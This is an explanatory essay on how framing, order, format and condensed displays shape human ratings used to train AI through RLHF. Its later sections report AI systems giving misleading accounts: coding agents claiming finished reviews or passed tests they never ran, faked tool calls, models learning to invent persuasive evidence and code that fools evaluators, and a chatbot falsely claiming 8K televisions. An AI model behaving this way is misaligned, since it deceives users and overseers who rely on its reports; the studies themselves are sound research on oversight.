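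The significance tests treat each answer as independent, but the 434 to 442 answers in each question group came from only nine people. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The team also discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This removed 33 of 60 people in the question experiment and 19 of 49 in the training experiment. The training experiment lost 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

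### Better labels, worse reward

People trained to judge clips by partial return gave answers that fitted the algorithm's assumption much better than the controls' answers did, but the reward learned from the trained group's answers led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of clips. Knox and colleagues had found that an algorithm that assumes people compare summed rewards needs pairs in which one clip ends early, and only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind.

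The team added 50 pairs in which one van reached the goal early, with labels computed from the true reward. Near-optimal driving then became more frequent in every group. The choice of clips may not explain everything, though, because the question experiment used the same pairs and its partial-return wording improved the learned reward.

Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of the data in the group shown partial returns but only 21% in the control group. Some of the improvement in the first group's learned reward may therefore come from more informative pairs rather than from seeing the returns.

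The team judged every difference in learned reward by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The improvement after the question about decision-making is especially hard to interpret because the labels had not moved towards regret.

### Where steering failed or missed its target

To test whether training carries over to a new task, the researchers trained new groups of 10 in the delivery game, then had them judge clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. People who had learned partial return still used it, with a match of 86.3%, against 60.0% for controls. For regret, the match was 72.6% with training and 72.9% without. The learned reward improved in both cases, although the regret labels again did not change in a way that would explain it.

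Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated focusing on the study at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to calculate their measure (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 is very good), although they agreed with it more. A score of 2.4 means focusing was still fairly easy, so the difficulty of the calculation seems a better explanation than tiredness. To calculate regret, people had to find the best remaining route on an unfamiliar map, whereas partial return only required adding up visible rewards. The team also notes that the controls were already close to regret, which left less to gain.

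Another follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. Regret measures how good the decision was, while a third measure, change in expected return, measures how good the result was. It is calculated by adding the rewards in the clip to the best total still available at the end, then subtracting the best total available at the start. To steer people towards this third measure, the team asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

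With 10 people per group, neither question significantly moved answers towards its target. The match with change in expected return rose from 67.8% to 69.4% with the "start with" question, and the match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% with the decision-making question. The "start with" question also unintentionally made answers fit regret significantly better, perhaps because people thought it was about which route to set out on. The learned reward improved with the "start with" question, but results for the decision-making question were mixed and depended on the amount of data.

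The researchers chose the wordings for the main question experiment by writing candidates and voting on them. The results with the tunnels suggest that even experts on these measures cannot reliably predict how raters will read a question, so a wording needs testing on raters before use.

### Gains, losses and reworded prompts

The classic evidence that wording changes choices comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other,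 there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

The Bradley–Terry formula would turn these answers into a reward difference of 0.94 in favour of the certain option under the first wording and 1.27 against it under the second. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this reversal to a tendency to avoid risks when thinking about gains and take them when thinking about losses.

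The task description, the criteria and any caption beside a clip can frame a rater's choice. "Choose the robot that delivers more parcels intact" and "choose the robot that breaks fewer parcels" may describe the same goal. But if one robot is cautious and the other takes risks, the wording could favour one of them, so the bias would not cancel when raters compare the two.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in data collected for language models. In one dataset, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The team found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded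 version.

Some of these differences would probably have appeared without any rewording. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. PluriHarms contains no identical repeats, so its data cannot separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. The rewording also changed the item people judged, not the question they answered about it. In the team's survey of minor rewordings, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores, but the survey had only 15 participants.

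Even if much of the inconsistency is unrelated to wording, it still affects the overall ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into halves by consistency, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

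### The order of questions and items

An earlier question can change the meaning of the next one. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to cover the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The question about American reporters apparently made people think about equal treatment.

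Raters face the same situation when a screen asks several questions about one item, such as whether a response is helpful and then whether it is safe. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested this with five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned 917 people to the versions and, for each version, collected three judgements per tweet on 3,000 tweets. They then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, ten times on each version's labels.

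| Screen | Tweets judged offensive | Tweets judged hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Hate speech, then offensive, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Offensive, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
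| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label, measured against answers from all five screens. Raters gave the fewest positive answers to both questions when the two appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the usual practice because it takes fewer clicks. When raters worked through all the tweets once for each question, they gave fewer positive answers to whichever question came second, perhaps partly because they were tired.

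The screen design also affected the trained models. The four models trained on labels from separate screens agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90 about which tweets were offensive, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed with the model trained on single-screen labels at only 0.68 to 0.75. This is good evidence that screen design can change a trained model as well as the labels, although the differences in accuracy were small.

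However, these labels were yes-or-no classifications. If people instead compared two tweets on the same screen, a shift that affected all tweets equally would cancel out, as with camera views.

The order of the items matters too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, and tended to score the next texts as less subjective. In robot training, a mediocre gait might look worse after a run of good ones. If good clips become more common as training progresses, the same gait could receive lower ratings later. Showing two clips side by side gives raters something to compare each clip with, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

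The clips in a pair also have an order, since one is on the left or plays first. Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 review of order effects found that people who revise a judgement after each piece of evidence tend to give later evidence more weight. Suppose a rater adds 0.4 to the score of whichever clip is on the left, and clip A's true score is 1 higher than clip B's. If A is always on the left, the fitted difference is 1.4. If the software places clips at random, A wins 80% of comparisons on the left and 65% on the right, or 72% overall, and the fitted difference is 0.96. Random placement therefore replaces a systematic error with a small loss of precision.

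### One at a time or two together

Random placement cannot help with biases that depend on whether raters see a second item. In a 1996 study of these biases, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

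Hsee's explanation was that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the dictionaries side by side lets people judge the number of entries. Similarly, a rater who sees a robot move 12 boxes and scuff one may mark it down for the scuff, and may recognize that 12 is impressive only when comparing it with a robot that moved 8.

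A related reversal depends on whether people choose between options or price each one. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. In both cases, the interface designer must choose whether raters score items or compare them.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two formats on responses from a small language model. People either scored single responses from 1 to 7 or chose between two responses, with ties allowed. For 500 pairs, the team then checked whether the scores implied the same winner as the direct choice.

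| Result of the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 41% |
| A tie in one, a winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues report this as a disagreement of about 60%, but most of it involves ties, and people also disagree with each other when they use the same format. To measure agreement between people on direct choices, the paper gives half credit when only one side declares a tie. By this measure, one person's choices had 62.7% agreement with the majority of three others'. The two formats agree outright in 41% of cases and only one gives a tie in another 45%, so the same rule puts their agreement at about 63%. The human data therefore give little reason to think that changing the format altered preferences more than changing the rater would have.

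The paper also reports results for reward models trained on either scores or comparisons from GPT-3.5 rather than people. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 64, and human evaluators compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. Picks from the reward models trained on scores won 39.2% of the time and picks from those trained on comparisons won 45.1%, while randomly chosen responses won 33.9%.

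When people scored the responses one at a time instead, the advantage disappeared, with gains of 5% for score-trained models and 4.3% for comparison-trained ones. The format used to evaluate a system can affect which training format seems better. This result doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of training format, because the comparison data contained almost twice as many labels and required a different fitting method.

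### When raters know they are training an AI

Instructions often tell raters what their answers are for, which can also change the answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The team told some participants that their choices would train an AI.

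Participants training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. They kept playing this way in a later session that did not train an AI. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university, reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by the same researchers, had described an earlier version of the effect.

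An algorithm that treated these choices as ordinary preferences would underestimate how much people value a small payout. But the changed answers may be more useful for learning how people want an AI to behave. They must be interpreted differently, because someone who is teaching chooses an answer partly for its effect on the learner.

Raters' beliefs about the learner matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed these beliefs by showing some raters a video before labelling began. One group saw a simulated car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. All the driving was legal, but the faster style left less room for error.

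People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would favour caution more than one from the safe group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

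Dandekar and colleagues did not train a policy on these answers, but in a separate simulation they trained an agent that moved at random 30% of the time in a grid with cliffs. Labels that assumed perfect control led to an average return of −4.07, and labels that assumed the actual error rate led to −3.70. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average returns were −8.45 and −7.36. The agent did worse with labels that assumed perfect control because it learned to walk close to cliffs, where a random move could send it over the edge.

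### Whose preferences are they?

If a designer teaches raters a rule and then learns a reward from their answers, the reward might reflect the designer's preferences instead of the raters'. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions leave people's reward functions fixed and change only how people use them to compare clips.

The reply is convincing for the delivery game because participants learned a coin's value from the researchers, while the algorithm still had to infer it from their answers. In a survey after the training experiment, people who had learned to judge by partial return agreed with that rule only moderately, at 4.2 on a 7-point scale, compared with 6.3 for regret. They could apply a rule they did not fully endorse, which need not distort the result if the algorithm assumes the same rule.

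The team also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the reward better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted both measures best, but no group's did. However, the team did not measure how much people thought a coin was worth before and after the interventions, so it assumed without testing that these values stayed fixed.

When nobody knows the true reward, labels alone may not show whether wording has changed people's values or only how they express them. Suppose raters compare the two delivery clips from the discussion of clip length, and choose the one that heads for the goal 98% of the time when asked about decision-making but only 12% of the time when asked about immediate outcomes. If a coin is known to be worth 1, the wording must have switched people from judging by regret to judging by partial return. If its value is unknown, the same answers also fit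 people who judge by partial return under both wordings but value a coin at −2 under the first and 1 under the second.

To check, researchers could collect answers under both wordings and fit a reward to each set, using the measure that its question was meant to encourage. If the wording changed only how raters expressed their values, the two rewards should agree apart from noise and scale. A clear disagreement would mean that the wording had changed raters' values or that raters had not used the intended measure. Agreement would be reassuring, though both wordings could still push values in the same direction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different measures, but their reason is that each measure reveals something the other misses.

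Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the assumption of fixed preferences more directly. Drawing on decades of psychology and survey research, they argue that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever comes to mind. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The reply from Hatgis-Kessell's team should therefore hold when the robot delivers the parcel in one trajectory and drops it in the other. It is much less likely to hold for questions such as how close a robot should pass to a stranger, where raters may have no settled view until the question prompts one.

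Whether replacing a rater's preference is a problem at all depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three:

- Extension: raters apply the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to assess.
- Evidence: raters supply information about facts or about what a community thinks.
- Authority: raters decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

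A designer who uses raters as an extension of their own judgement may steer them freely. The 2017 instruction to prefer a pendulum that was still in view is an example. If raters provide evidence, steering is justified when it makes their answers more accurate. Steering is hardest to defend when raters are supposed to have authority, because the designer would be influencing the raters' decision. Coyne points out that a question's wording can suggest a role. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the designer's judgement, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" calls for the rater's own decision.

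Dandekar and colleagues propose a test for material, such as videos, that raters see before labelling. By this test, showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour helps them judge it, while hiding its failures in order to get the desired labels is manipulation. Question wording has no equivalent test, because a question such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is neither true nor false. A designer can at least store the exact question with each label, so that anyone who later fits a reward to the answers knows what the raters were judging.

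## What changes when raters see a summary or only the result?

A rater can watch all of a 1.5-second clip, but a coding agent may work for hours, reading files, editing them and running commands. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. To compare two sessions of that length in full, a rater would have to follow more than a hundred actions and their results for one preference label. Many raters would skim, or give up before reaching the part that matters.

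Designers therefore shorten what raters see. There are four main ways to do it, and each hides different errors.

| What raters see | What they can miss | What a policy could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Selected moments | Faults between those moments | Credit for handling them well while neglecting the rest |
| A summary by a third party | Anything the writer overlooks or misunderstands | Freedom to fail in ways the writer tends not to mention |
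| The agent's own report | Work the agent skipped or did badly without admitting it | A higher score for better reports instead of better work |
| The final output alone | Shortcuts, luck and damage along the way, and faults that take time to find | A higher score for cheaper methods and harder-to-find faults |

The last column follows from Lang and colleagues' proof that when raters can't see everything, policies can be rewarded for appearing to do well. The proof doesn't show how often policies find and use these openings, and there is much more evidence on this for reports and final outputs than for selected moments.

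### Picking out the important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that makes a short video of the key moments in an agent's play. It uses the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward after each action it could take. The importance of a situation s is the gap between the best and worst of these estimates:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all available actions a.

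Their test game was a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. If the agent's estimated score is 900 points for turning away from a ghost and 100 for running into it, the importance of that moment is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor, the estimates might be 900 and 880, for an importance of only 20. The program ran 50 games and kept the five most important moments that were far enough apart. It showed each one within a 40-step excerpt so that viewers could see what came before and after.

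Amir and Amir asked 40 people to compare three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for picking the better agent. Each summary showed highlights, random excerpts or the first excerpts of play.

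The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random excerpts. For example, if people chose correctly 70% of the time with random excerpts, they would choose correctly 85% of the time with highlights. The advantage was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people it was significant for all three. A variant that avoids showing several similar moments helped people tell the two weaker agents apart.

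The first excerpts were much worse than either alternative. They were particularly misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early, and some participants expected it to die soon. Raters who watch a long trajectory from the beginning until they run out of time could make the same mistake.

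### Dramatic moments and ordinary behaviour

Neither experiment tested whether participants could judge how an agent usually behaves, which is harder than choosing the better of two agents. Some participants based their choice on a single event, such as Pac-Man getting caught. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give rare events too much or too little weight.

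Suppose two delivery robots face an emergency in 5 of every 100 moments. Robot A earns 10 points in each emergency and 1 in each ordinary moment, while robot B earns 6 and 1.5. Over 100 moments, B earns 172.5 points and A earns 145. But a video of only the emergencies shows A earning 10 points each time to B's 6, so training on judgements of such videos would favour A.

Highlights can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the most important situations even if one is far better overall, and proposes summaries built around disagreements between agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier study in which seeing critical moments from Pong gave people an appropriate level of trust in two agents, but argues that importance alone is too narrow a basis for choosing what to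 show.

Another weakness is that importance is calculated from the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may not recognise a situation that people would consider important, so the video could leave out its worst mistakes. If engineers used such videos for RLHF, training might change these estimates along with the behaviour, and a policy could score better if its estimates ranked its failures as unimportant. A separate model could calculate importance instead. None of these studies trained a policy on judgements of highlights, so the problem remains hypothetical.

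### A summary by another writer

A text summary can describe patterns that five excerpts cannot show. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a program described in sentences what an agent saw and did during 50 episodes in a small grid world. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then condensed these sentences into a summary of the agent's strategy. One summary gave 15 to 25 steps as the typical length of an agent's episodes, and the measured average was 20.25.

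Participants preferred these descriptions to highlight videos and identified agents at least as well with them. The descriptions also largely agreed with summaries by six experts. This is good evidence that text can convey a strategy, but the tasks were simple and the program could put everything relevant into words. A description of a robot arm might omit a slight wobble if the captions had no phrase for it.

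Summaries can also leave out rare faults. The team generated ten summaries per agent and measured how close each was in meaning to the average of the ten. They chose the fifth closest, because the closest summaries tended to be general and the most distant to focus on particular situations. This is a sensible way to describe typical behaviour, but if an agent drops a parcel in one episode out of 50, the chosen summary may not mention it, and raters who rely on the summary would then have no reason to mark the agent down.

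### From Reddit posts to web research

In OpenAI's early research on language models, raters came to see less of the evidence as tasks grew longer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The posts were short, so raters could check each summary against the full post.

Having raters read whole books before judging summaries was impractical. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarise short sections, then summarise the summaries until only one remained. Raters judged individual steps. At the higher levels, they compared a new summary with the earlier summaries beneath it instead of with the book. This let them work quickly without reading the book, but they couldn't tell from what they were shown if a lower summary had left out a murder.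 People who had read the books did the final evaluation. They gave about 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the average score for summaries written by people.

*WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, used a model that searched the web to answer questions and collected quotations from what it found. Raters saw these quotations beside the answers they compared. The quotations were meant to make facts easier to check, since researching every question independently would have taken raters much longer. People preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

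Raters could see whether the quotations supported an answer, but not whether the model had passed over pages that contradicted it. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model would pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources did not reflect the evidence fairly, and had already seen signs of this. The model quoted real pages accurately, so checking the quotations more carefully would not have exposed a biased selection.

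### When the agent writes the report

Coding agents usually finish with a message about what they did. The message is convenient for raters, but it is written by the same policy that RLHF is training, so the policy can raise its score either by doing better work or by describing the same work more favourably.

The reports leave out most of the agent's actions. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, they mentioned about one action in eleven, and the typical report made four claims. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the actions by type. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, because few readers want to know about every file search, but the missing actions may include the ones a rater would need to check a claim. According to one report, all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

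Reports also tended to resemble the plan more closely when the agent had departed from it (a rank correlation of 0.55 between departure and resemblance). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only broad types of action, such as reading or writing, so this is a rough measure. It still suggests that a rater checking for departures from the plan will find the report least helpful when the agent has departed from it.

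*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions against the recorded work, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. It also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. In one session, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place.

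Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not see a single distinctive line from at least one of the files. The reports from these incomplete runs fell into three groups:

- 53% claimed a complete review.
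- 28% did not mention the gap.
- 20% admitted it.

Agents that had looked at every file missed 32% of the planted defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%. Raters who scored the runs only by the number of defects found would have given the lowest scores to the agents that admitted a gap. The team designed the tasks to demand thorough reading and made them harder when simpler versions did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to agent work in general.

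A small calculation shows how training could encourage such reports. Suppose raters give 5 points for a report of a complete review and 3 for one that admits a gap, and the developer subtracts 0.1 points for each file the agent reads, to save computing time. In a task with 20 files, an agent that reads them all earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. One that reads ten and admits it earns 3 − 1 = 2, and one that reads ten but claims to have read 20 earns 5 − 1 = 4. Training will therefore favour the false claim unless raters can see which files the agent opened.

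Yang and colleagues describe two trained systems that behaved this way. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicted the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until the developers added a rule against it.

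OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three later OpenAI models, which still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs. This does not prove that the new training had no effect, because the team did not test o3 on the same tasks.

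Giving raters the action log as well would expose many of these claims, provided the log comes from software outside the agent's control. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Judging only the finished answer

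*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a finished answer. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

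The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and the other from the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison website. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

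Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the other task had 10 students with programming experience. They assessed outputs for 250 questions in each task and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of answers | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
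|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely improved at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setting and 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these shares only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

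The trained reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, an evaluator was certain a program was correct after it passed four tests, although it passed only 27% of the full test set.

Models trained on actual correctness instead became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

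### Too little time or too little information?

The evaluators had access to everything they needed but lacked time. In the reading task, they could consult the whole passage but had 3 minutes for each question. In the programming task, they could run the program on inputs of their choice but had 10 minutes for each program.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Adults read about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, so reading a whole passage would take about 16 minutes. In 3 minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of the passage, or search it for a few phrases from the argument. Evaluators used the full 3 minutes both before and after training. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, while the benchmark had 34.

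More time would probably have helped, since groups of people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results do not show how many errors came from haste. The cause matters for choosing a remedy because a longer deadline can help a rater who has the passage but not one who sees only an agent's report.

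Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task scored answers and arguments without seeing the story. The models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in the earlier study had not seen the whole story either, although those judges had other help.

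The policy also lacked information, because the software cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. Since the policy could seldom produce the correct answer except by chance, it had almost no way to raise its score other than producing more persuasive arguments.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore mattered a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show whether it mattered more to the policy or to the reward model. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur with the newer model, even with the cuts, so it also depended on other details of the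 set-up.

The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The original human results are still good evidence that people with little time approve many persuasive wrong answers, but weaker evidence that RLHF produces such answers when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

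### The case for condensing

Raters can miss errors even when they have the full record. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). In the first study, participants could consult a full trace of the agent's actions, explanations and screenshots, with summaries of groups of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. Many found the trace long and repetitive.

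The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short explanation linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the explanation and 15 of 23 with the checklist, which took the longest to use. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the differences may not be due to the displays. But participants who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the steps can show a sound plan without revealing a mistake in how the agent carried it out.

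For the third study, the team combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to the relevant step. New participants judged eight answers each, half with the original trace and half with the new display. They were right 35 times out of 48 with the original and 37 with the new display. The paper's figures imply that they approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the original trace and none with the new display.

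The new display did save time when participants caught an error, taking them 230 seconds on average instead of 271. It also made them more confident in the wrong answers they approved (4.8 on a 7-point scale, against 3.6), possibly because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the checklist showed a green tick beside it.

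These results support using condensed displays to find the relevant part of a long record, but they give little reason to expect more accurate labels. The HIGHLIGHTS experiments show that a well-chosen summary can lead to better judgements than other excerpts of similar length, but Amir and Amir had no group that watched complete games.

No published experiment appears to have asked raters to label the same trajectories in full and in summary, then trained a reward model or policy on each set of labels. The nearest comparison is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which trained one reward model on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct and another on people's judgements of every step in the solution. When each reward model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to a problem, the first chose a correct one 72.4% of the time and the second 78.2%. Part of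 that difference may come from the step labels marking exactly where a solution went wrong. A program checked the final answers, so the experiment does not show how people would have judged the same solutions with the steps hidden.

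## What if the consequences come after the judgement?

A rater with the full record and plenty of time can still misjudge behaviour whose effects have not happened yet. Suppose a shopping chatbot recommends a television and the shop then asks the customer to rate the conversation. The customer has read the whole conversation, but the value of the advice depends on how good the television is, and it won't arrive for three days.

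Lang and colleagues studied raters who miss part of what has already happened, such as an error left out of a log. A fuller log solves that problem. But no transcript can include a delivery that happens after the rating, so the customer has to predict what the television will be like, based largely on what the chatbot said. A customer who has just heard that the television is excellent will expect it to be excellent and rate the advice highly.

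*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on ratings given before the consequences are known rewards a policy for raising expectations, whether or not its advice is useful. It proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a judgement, called hindsight feedback.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "television A has 8K resolution". Let EU(s) be the total reward the customer can expect if s is true and they act on the advice as they now intend to. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects the foresight value, which averages EU over what the customer believes:

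foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s), summed over all states s.

Here b(s) is the probability that the customer gives to s after the conversation. The hindsight value uses different probabilities:

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × EU(s), summed over all states s.

These probabilities, w(s), come from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes and has not read the conversation.

Advice affects both values through EU(s) because it changes what the customer does, as it is meant to. But under foresight it also changes the probabilities. When the chatbot claims that television A has 8K resolution, it raises b for the state where this is true and leaves w unchanged.

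### One purchase, rated twice

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three, all with only 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that the first and third had 8K, and the customer bought the first. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none did, and the customer bought nothing.

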